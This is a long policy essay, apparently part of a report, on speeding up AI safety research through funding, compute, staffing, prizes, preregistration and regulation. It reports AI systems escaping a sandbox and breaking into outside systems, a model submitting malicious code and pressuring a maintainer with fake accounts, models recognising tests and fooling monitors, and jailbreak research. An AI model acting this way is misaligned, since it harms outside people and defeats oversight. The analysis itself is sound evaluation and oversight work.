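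A funder would learn little by funding the projects one after another, because a result in economics is almost no help in judging a training method. This approach would also be slow. If each project took two years and AISI funded ten at a time, the last ten would finish after 12 years. Running them all at once would waste little, because a second success would also be useful.

The comparison with OWS is weakest at the final stage, when results have to be judged. All six OWS vaccines were held to the same efficacy threshold in the same kind of trial, but the alignment projects will produce many different kinds of results, and no common test can rank them. AISI's reviewers judged proposals, and judging findings is a different task.

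The fund is also small. Its £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, less than 0.3 percent of what the US government had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said at the launch that alignment progress was "not happening fast enough", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the average grant size would have cost another £18 million, though AISI has not said how many of them deserved funding.

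UK AISI originally planned to open a second funding round in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A mathematician or economist thinking of moving into alignment needs to know that there will be money after the first grant, so interrupting the funding loses some of the time that the first round saved.

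### Reserved compute and access to models

Many safety experiments need large amounts of compute, meaning time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

The team never got close to that share, according to half a dozen people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Its budget came up for review every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after the team's two leaders had resigned. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for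 compute".

One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. Over four years, the team would get 80 units if the promise meant 20 percent every year, but only 20 units if it meant 5 percent a year. The company could also have given the team 1 or 2 percent a year at first and left most of the computing until the fourth year, when the research might have been too late.

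The promise also covered only the chips OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total compute had tripled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 stock would have been less than 7 percent of the total after one year and less than 1 percent after three.

Pfizer's contract with OWS specified a number of doses, a price and a condition for payment. A promise of compute could be just as specific, stating the number of chip-hours per quarter, naming who can use them, and letting an outsider check the records. It should also stay in force if the company reorganizes. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created another team in 2024 to promote the company's mission and later disbanded it too.

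Reserving compute for unproven projects is otherwise a good purchase, because little of it has to be wasted. A company can lend idle chips to its other teams and take them back when a safety project needs them, much as a vaccine plant can switch to another product. The main loser is the product team that has to give the chips back, which is probably why an informal promise fails. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment lost its only effective advocate when Ilya Sutskever, its other leader, stopped working at the company after the failed attempt to remove its chief executive in November 2023, though one of them said the team had been short of compute from the start.

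Some waiting protects the quality of the evidence. A small pilot can show that an experiment doesn't measure what its designers think it does, and running the full version first would make the same mistake on a larger scale. A sensible reserve would therefore give every approved project enough compute for a pilot immediately and release the rest once the pilot worked.

Researchers outside the companies have less computing power. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, offers free use of 256 A100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2020. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists dozens of papers that used it. One showed how to bypass GPT-4's safeguards automatically, and another showed how to remove nearly all refusals from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. But CAIS now accepts new outside users only if they already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The Alignment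 Project offered its researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that helps fund it.

More chips alone would speed up research by a limited amount. If compute and labour matter equally, as in Cotra's formula, doubling compute alone makes research about 1.4 times faster.

Donors can buy chips, but not access to a model that a company has not released. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that companies contribute model access and computing credits to a research consortium led by two US government funders of science. In return, they would get publicly funded research on their own problems and early use of the results. That might persuade a company to share a model it already sells. It seems less likely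 to work for an unreleased model, where the company has more to lose from a leak or an embarrassing result.

### Facilities and staff prepared in advance

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked the outside organizations Redwood Research and METR to help investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI.

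Redwood could help quickly because it already had the staff. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had awarded it $36.6 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and on models that only pretend to accept their training. Nobody could have known then that this investigation would be needed. A funder that started recruiting after the break-in would have been months late.

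The break-even formula for factories also works for a team like this. Say ten specialists cost $5 million a year, recruiting them after an incident would take six months, and there is a 50 percent chance of needing them in a given year. Hiring them in advance is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than about $0.8 million. The true threshold is lower because, unlike an idle vaccine plant, the specialists can do useful work while they wait.

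Training researchers takes longer than hiring them, so a funder who wanted several hundred trained safety researchers in 2026 could not have got them that year at any price. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and says that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure overstates the programme's effect, because MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants and some of those it admits would have entered the field anyway.

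Governments also have to keep the staff they train, which Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the American and British AI institutes have struggled to do. The British institute, AISI, has hired more than 100 technical staff, and the British government's October 2026 plan for AI promises it more money, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). The largest named programme in that plan is for biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). This money prepares facilities before an emergency, but it is mostly meant to deal with the misuse of AI and would not do much for alignment research.

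Secure computing facilities need the most lead time. Kraprayoon expects that protecting AI infrastructure against hostile governments will take several years of research, so the work has to begin well before anyone trains the model that needs it. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the danger of careless work, since an experiment at a badly isolated test site can cause a real security incident. Bad management at a Baltimore plant similarly wasted an investment in vaccine. Specialists should try to break out of a new facility before anyone puts a dangerous model in it.

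### Faster grant decisions

*The Alignment Project*, the official notice for the project's first round, set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and planned decisions for 5 to 19 November, eight to ten weeks later. It allowed one week for sorting the first-stage applications, of which there were more than 800. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the awards were announced on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline, though applicants may have heard privately before then. UK AISI also planned on about eight to ten weeks for its Challenge Fund, another grant programme.

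Part of that time is useful. The Alignment Project scheduled four weeks for shortlisted applicants to improve their proposals with an AISI researcher. Cutting those weeks would probably make the research worse, but proposals could spend less time in a queue without that harm.

#### How few grantmakers there are

Proposals wait partly because there are too few people to assess them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, though he calls this a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million each. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years, says he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected or wait too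 long because nobody had time to assess them.

His former colleague Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), says in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. He also expected the organization's main donor to fund about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. That looks high, because by September Berger expected Coefficient Giving to give away $2 billion in total that year, with half going to global health charities and the rest covering AI and its other causes.

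People who replied to Muehlhauser's post disagreed about the bottleneck. The blogger Scott Alexander named five established organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that another fund hires temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that there were about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, which doesn't sound like too many to handle. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the slowest part of the job is creating new organizations, which means finding a gap and recruiting someone to fill it.

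The shortage seems real for new projects. It is a much less convincing explanation for funding gaps at established organizations, since a funder that already knows their work can approve a larger grant in an afternoon. Muehlhauser gives other reasons for those gaps, including that some groups want to depend less on one funder and that some extra spending would do good but not enough to meet his organization's bar for funding.

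Far more money may be coming. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A month earlier, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price, but the fund is not reserved for safety research. The example Anthropic gives is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

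If each grantmaker handles $30 million a year, every additional $1 billion a year requires 33 more grantmakers, which is about the low end of Hazell's estimate of the number worldwide. The new money could also disappear quickly. TNW points out that if AI companies' share prices fell, the budget for examining those companies would fall too.

#### Accepting more failures

Funders could also check each proposal less thoroughly. Hazell thinks they have already started to. Suppose 50 percent of the projects chosen by careful review turn out useful, compared with 40 percent of those chosen by quick review. A funder using quick review would then need 25 percent more money to get the same number of useful projects. For a fund the size of the Alignment Project, that is about £7 million more, and work might start three months sooner.

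Most of this risk is financial. A hasty grant may fund a weak paper, but other researchers can still reject it. The exception is a project that would do harm if it succeeded, for instance by making AI more capable or publishing a method of attack. One commenter replying to Muehlhauser thinks Coefficient Giving's own early grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. Reviewers working quickly should therefore still check for conflicts of interest and dangerous research, even if they spend less time predicting which projects will work.

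Kraprayoon recommends that the US National Science Foundation use its existing fast grants for AI safety and security, and recruit researchers for fixed terms to run them. A fellowship that also trained young scientists would cost around $40 million a year including the grants, or $5 million to $10 million as a pilot. He cites an earlier fast-grant scheme in which more than 10 percent of projects led to transformative results. That result is hard to judge without the same figure for ordinary grants.

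### Prizes and purchase commitments

A funder that can describe the result it wants may be able to offer a prize instead of choosing whom to back. In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), the policy researcher Oscar Delaney argued that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, judges can check a solution cheaply, and publicity helps. He cites the self-driving car contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as an example.

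His best candidate in AI safety is hardware for verifying how compute is used. If countries agreed to limit the training of new models, inspectors would need to know that a data centre was only running finished models (inference) and not secretly training others. One proposal is to refit data centres so that they can only do inference. A funder could specify what the hardware must block, its maximum cost and how well it must resist tampering, and then have engineers attack it. The funder could offer a prize for a working prototype, or an AMC for a set number of devices. An AMC is particularly attractive here because a manufacturer would have almost no buyers until governments signed an agreement. Kraprayoon suggests an AMC for a related product, secure computing clusters big enough to train large models.

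Delaney doubts that anyone could write such a specification for alignment. A panel of experts could award billions of dollars to whoever solves the problem, but he expects progress to come in many smaller steps, which a single prize at the end would reward poorly. Researchers would also learn what impresses the panel. Prizes are more promising for narrower problems. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger they had planted in an AI model, a task with a right or wrong answer. CAIS's *Field Building* describes a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety tests, which take more judgment to compare.

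#### A badly specified target

AI control, the study of how to keep a system from doing harm even if it tries to, falls in between. Delaney imagines a prize for using a weak model to catch the malicious actions of a stronger one. Suppose the test has 10,000 actions, ten of them malicious, and the prize goes to any system that catches at least nine. A system that flagged every action would win but be useless. Even if the rules limited false alarms to 1 percent of harmless actions, a winner could still raise about ten false alarms for each real one. Contestants could also tune their systems to the published examples, so the judges would need attacks that nobody had seen.

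Organizers have to settle these rules before anyone enters, for the same reason the FDA published its efficacy threshold before the trials finished. A large prize with poor rules can waste money and, worse, draw researchers away from more important work.

#### Secrecy and repeated work

A contestant who shares an early result helps rivals win, so teams keep their tools and failed attempts to themselves and duplicate each other's work. If five teams each spend $2 million solving the same intermediate problem, $8 million of the $10 million pays for duplicated work. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way, including some for promising failures, on condition that the winners publish. For sensitive work, such as work on a flaw in security hardware, a public contest may be a bad idea.

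#### Who pays for the failures

Contestants who bear the risk of failure want compensation for it. A team that would spend $2 million for a one-in-ten chance of winning needs a prize of at least $20 million to break even, unless it also values the prestige highly. Many academic groups couldn't raise the $2 million, so Delaney would combine prizes with grants.

He also thinks delaying payment suits donors whose investments are growing fast, since their money may more than double before they pay it out. A commenter replied that this works only if the donor expects better returns than the contestants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to a researcher than £1 million today. That seems right, though few university researchers own shares in AI companies. Whatever the returns, an independent body that can't back out should hold the money, because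 after Superalignment, researchers have good reason to discount a promise that a company can quietly drop.

### Calls for a crash programme

Several writers have asked for a "Manhattan Project" or "Operation Warp Speed" for AI, but they want to speed up very different things.

| Proposal | Safety and security work | Work that makes AI more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) | Shared safety rules, isolated government data centres, models for outside scientists to study | Training models more powerful than companies can afford |
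| Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) | Protection against spies, common tests | Automating AI research within a year |
| Kraprayoon | Testing, hardware security, safety of AI agents, fellowships | None directly |

The 2023 proposal has safety in its title and would pay for some useful things, especially data centres and access for outside scientists. But it would also spend several billion dollars on models beyond the commercial frontier, some of them possibly dangerous, so that the government could learn years in advance what was coming. Its writer accepts that this might produce a superintelligence by accident and would rather find out under controlled conditions. An escape from a company's sandbox in 2026 makes it harder to be confident that the conditions would be controlled. The financial argument has weakened too, now that investors value a single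 AI company at $1.5 trillion.

In the *Washington Examiner* article, the economist Sebastien Laye borrows the name of OWS for a programme meant to make AI research ten times more productive. Laye was "certain" that a year of coordination would be enough, but overlooks that OWS had to spend public money because companies would not take the risk by themselves. AI companies are already racing to automate their research. If Soares is right about serial theory work, paying these companies to go faster would also use up time that safety researchers can't recover with more money.

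Of the three plans, Kraprayoon's is the closest to an Operation Warp Speed for AI safety. It is also by far the smallest, and if Congress provides no new money, it relies on moving 5 to 10 percent of existing federal AI research funds.

### What each purchase would buy

The times below are rough estimates, and the last column gives the check that a funder should keep however urgent the work becomes.

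| Purchase | Time it could save | Money at risk | Check that must stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many research bets at once | Years, compared with funding them in turn | £27 million for 60 projects | Independent tests of each result |
| Reserved compute | Three months or more for each refused request | The value of idle chips, which is small if other teams can borrow them | A successful pilot before the full experiment |
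| Staff ready in advance | About six months of recruitment, or years of training | About $5 million a year for ten specialists | Freedom to report what they find |
| Secure facilities | Possibly several years | The cost of the building if nobody needs it | Attempts to break out before a dangerous model goes in |
| Faster grants | About three months | About 25 percent more for the same number of useful projects | Review for conflicts of interest and dangerous research |
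| Prizes and AMCs | Unknown, and probably most for verification hardware | Little for the funder if nobody succeeds, but contestants lose what they spent | Rules and independent judges chosen before anyone enters |

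## Keeping the standard of evidence fixed in AI safety research

Faster research does little good if researchers choose what counts as success after seeing the results. In 2020 the FDA published its efficacy threshold before the large trials began, required companies to adjust their statistics for each interim look at the data, and kept the authorization decision separate from the officials buying the vaccines. Nobody has set an equivalent standard for claims that an AI model is safe.

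A developer could agree in advance on how to test a single safety claim. For example, an outside laboratory might give the model 3,000 tasks the developer has never seen, run them once, and reject the claim if the model tries even once to switch off its monitoring. Everyone would then know what counts as a failure, and the developer couldn't quietly swap in an easier test.

### Fixing the test in advance

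The scoring method alone can change a result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) publicly registered a plan, then scored 60,112 responses from six leading models on four safety benchmarks. In a smaller follow-up, asking the same questions in open-ended form instead of as multiple choice moved most scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Replacing the AI judge with a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. A developer who could choose the method after seeing the results could easily find one that made its model look better.

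Registering the plan also exposed a mistake. Some of the original questions were meant to measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but turned out to test factual recall. Gringras added proper sycophancy questions in a public amendment and kept the old ones as a comparison. Without the registered plan, readers might never have known about the change.

Trying many versions of an experiment raises the chance of a false success, just as checking a vaccine trial's results many times does. Suppose a safety method does nothing, and each test has a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. A researcher who tries 15 versions has a 54 percent chance of at least one false success. An automated researcher doing 48 half-hour runs in a day would have a 91 percent chance, if the runs were independent. One remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of versions, but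 that works only if the researcher reports how many there were. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they tested along the way.

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues did not require it, and that researchers in other fields who had tried it recommended it even though it can make projects longer. The voluntary checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes an item on whether a test's developers published its design before building it.

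Preregistration need not cause a long delay, because researchers can explore freely and register only the final test, on which their claim rests. Skipping registration saves a little time but weakens the evidence, a tradeoff OWS mostly avoided.

### Outside tests and legal gates

A fixed test still needs a judge who doesn't gain from a pass. UK AISI, the British testing institute, does some of this judging. In one set of tests, it checked whether Anthropic's models would continue an act of sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned that its methods were still in development. Nobody had agreed beforehand what rate would be too high, so it is also unclear what should follow from a figure like 7 percent.

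Independent replication is rarer. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software and also tested that model, and for that reason shared the code and called for another team to repeat the work with a different model.

#### The American framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

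The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence. Its threshold determines which models deserve a closer look, unlike the FDA's 50 percent threshold, which determined which vaccines could pass. The order's threshold also measures what a model can do, which doesn't show whether the model will behave well.

The review period shrank while officials were drafting the order. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. One case suggests that a shorter period could leave too little time to analyse a serious incident. AISI detected one in its own testing on 28 July 2026 and published its analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October, 87 days later, which would have fitted within 90 days but not 30.

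Much of that time went into building new tests, though, which AISI could then run on eight models. Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests, but it is probably too short to work out why a model behaved unexpectedly. A government that wants short reviews should therefore pay for the tests in advance, much as OWS paid for factories.

#### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission much stronger powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's information is not enough to show compliance or when it wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk.

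Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and access to the systems that host it. It can also make the company turn off logging that would record what the testers do. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership or staff the expert shares with AI providers, and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. This check is sensible but may be awkward to apply, because the organizations with the most experience of testing these models, such as METR, have worked with the companies.

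If an evaluation raises serious concern, *Article 93* (European Commission) lets the Commission ask the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market after only a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law.

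| | FDA and COVID-19 vaccines | US framework | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it demand evidence? | Yes | No, developers volunteer it | Yes, including weights and source code |
| Can it stop a release? | Nobody can sell a vaccine without its permission | Not under this order | Yes, but it has to act |
| Is there a published pass mark? | 50 percent efficacy | No | No |

The difference in the second row matters most. A vaccine could not be sold until the FDA decided, so a slow or understaffed regulator delayed the company. In Europe, a model can normally go on sale unless the Commission intervenes, so protection comes later if the regulator is slow. The Commission also prefers to start with talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report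 that judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

### Three million clean trials

Even an honest and independent test can reveal little about rare failures. By the rule of three, n trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/n. The last column below assumes a model that handles 100 million requests a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
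|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 100 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of safety tests. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight has 2,100 prompts, which lowers that limit to 1 in 701. These tests are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to rule out rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur also reviewed nine public safety documents and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and tests.

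Three million trials would be infeasible for a vaccine, but with enough money, researchers can run that many on a model at once. At one cent per short answer, the trials would cost $30,000. At $10 per long task that the model does by itself, they would cost $30 million, which is a lot for a research group but affordable for a leading AI company.

A large number of trials provides less evidence if the trials resemble one another. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest. If each template yields 25 prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the effective number of trials by 3.4. Three million prompts without a failure would then rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 300,000.

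Skilled testers can do better than a long list of prompts. Suppose an expert who spends a week attacking a model would find a dangerous failure in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the expert finds nothing, that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model fails 1 time in 2,000 rather than 1 time in 1,000. Both percentages in the expert example are invented. To measure how often testers catch a dangerous fault, developers need a model that they know has one, and they rarely report this rate.

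This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that fails only on a kind of request the tests leave out can pass any number of tests and still fail every day in use. Kaur compared two major benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. That comparison used ordinary conversations, so the benchmarks may still be a fair sample of deliberate attacks.

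### Models that recognize tests

A model can also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. The incident AISI detected in July 2026 shows how hard this makes test results to interpret.

AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

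AISI's researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning to see how often each model concluded that its tools' responses were fake.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Concluded that tool responses were fake |
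|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the drop from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for its successor came from better behavior or from being better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. GPT-5.5's clean record is also doubtful, because when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles. It might attack more often if attacking were easier.

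Suppose a model passes three million tests but recognizes 99 percent of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, so they rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000, not 1 in a million. If it recognizes every test, the results don't show how it behaves in real use, and buying more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

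Asking the model what it would do is no substitute for testing it, because it can give acceptable answers and still fail the test. AISI's researchers edited the notes Mythos 5 was working from to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of this evidence, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would do real harm, but it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 such edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

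More realistic tests would help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in a setting that the models could not reliably tell from real use, and found no confirmed sabotage of research. GPT-6 Astra's 89 percent suggests that such settings will be harder to build for newer models.

A model that believes a scene is fake may also behave worse than it would if it believed the scene was real, so a bad result could be a false alarm. AISI recommends taking such results seriously anyway. That seems right, because Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated, and its false belief did not protect them.

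### When results arrive faster than reviewers

Someone also has to check the research itself, and AI can now produce it faster than people can read it. Theoretical computer science was affected early. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, and lists 1,665 submissions for that year. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

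STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If every paper went to three of them, each would read about 50 papers, compared with 24 at the old volume. Outside reviewers do some of the reading, but they are busy too, and the committee has to notify authors three months after the deadline.

The conference responded with rules it calls experiments. Each author can appear on at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Every paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

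These rules discourage people from submitting work they don't understand, which should save reviewers time. But a good talk doesn't show that a theorem is true, and someone with a correct proof may explain it badly. Checking results is harder in AI safety research. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, but no program can yet confirm that a model will behave well in untested situations.

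*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) points out that AI can speed up reviewing as well. But reviewing has to keep pace with research. Suppose a field produces 100 results a month and can check 100. If AI makes researchers five times as productive and reviewers twice as productive, 300 unchecked results pile up every month. After a year the backlog is 3,600, or 18 months of reviewing. The field could hire more reviewers or accept fewer papers for review, but it would also be tempted to check each paper less carefully. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the paper, especially if both are copies of the same model.

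A funder who pays for automated research should therefore use the same grant to pay for checking it. Funders can pay for a good deal of replication, but people with the experience to judge whether an experiment measures the right thing are much scarcer.

### Finding failures after release

Perhaps developers don't need all this evidence before release. Vaccine trials missed the rare harms, and regulators found them by monitoring millions of vaccinated people. An AI company can monitor its product more closely than regulators can monitor a vaccine. Nobody can reverse an injection, but the company can withdraw a faulty model within hours.

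For failures that are easy to notice and repair, real use also tests a model better than any laboratory could, because it provides trials that laboratory tests cannot. If a company sends 1 percent of its 100 million daily requests to a new model, it collects three million genuine trials in three days. At a failure rate of one in a million, it should expect about three failures, and it can fix the model before sending it the other 99 percent of requests.

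It works only if the company notices the failures. A monitor that catches one failure in ten takes 30 days to provide the same evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found four cases in which models had broken into real outside systems. One dated from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August because an earlier, smaller search had missed the relevant transcripts.

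A model's own explanations can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo harm it has already done, such as data theft, and a company can't recall a model whose weights other people have downloaded. Vaccine injuries happened to one person at a time, and six weeks passed between the first Johnson & Johnson injections and the pause. But copies of an AI model share the same weights, so one unusual instruction or event could make thousands of them fail within minutes.

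If a single failure could be catastrophic, neither method provides enough evidence. A model handling 100 million requests a day handles 36.5 billion a year. To be 95 percent confident of no more than one failure a year on average, a developer would need about 110 billion clean trials, and waiting for the first failure in real use would risk the catastrophe that testing is meant to prevent. The developer would have to limit what the model can reach, so that a failure can't do irreversible damage. AISI drew the same lesson from its own incident and now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.
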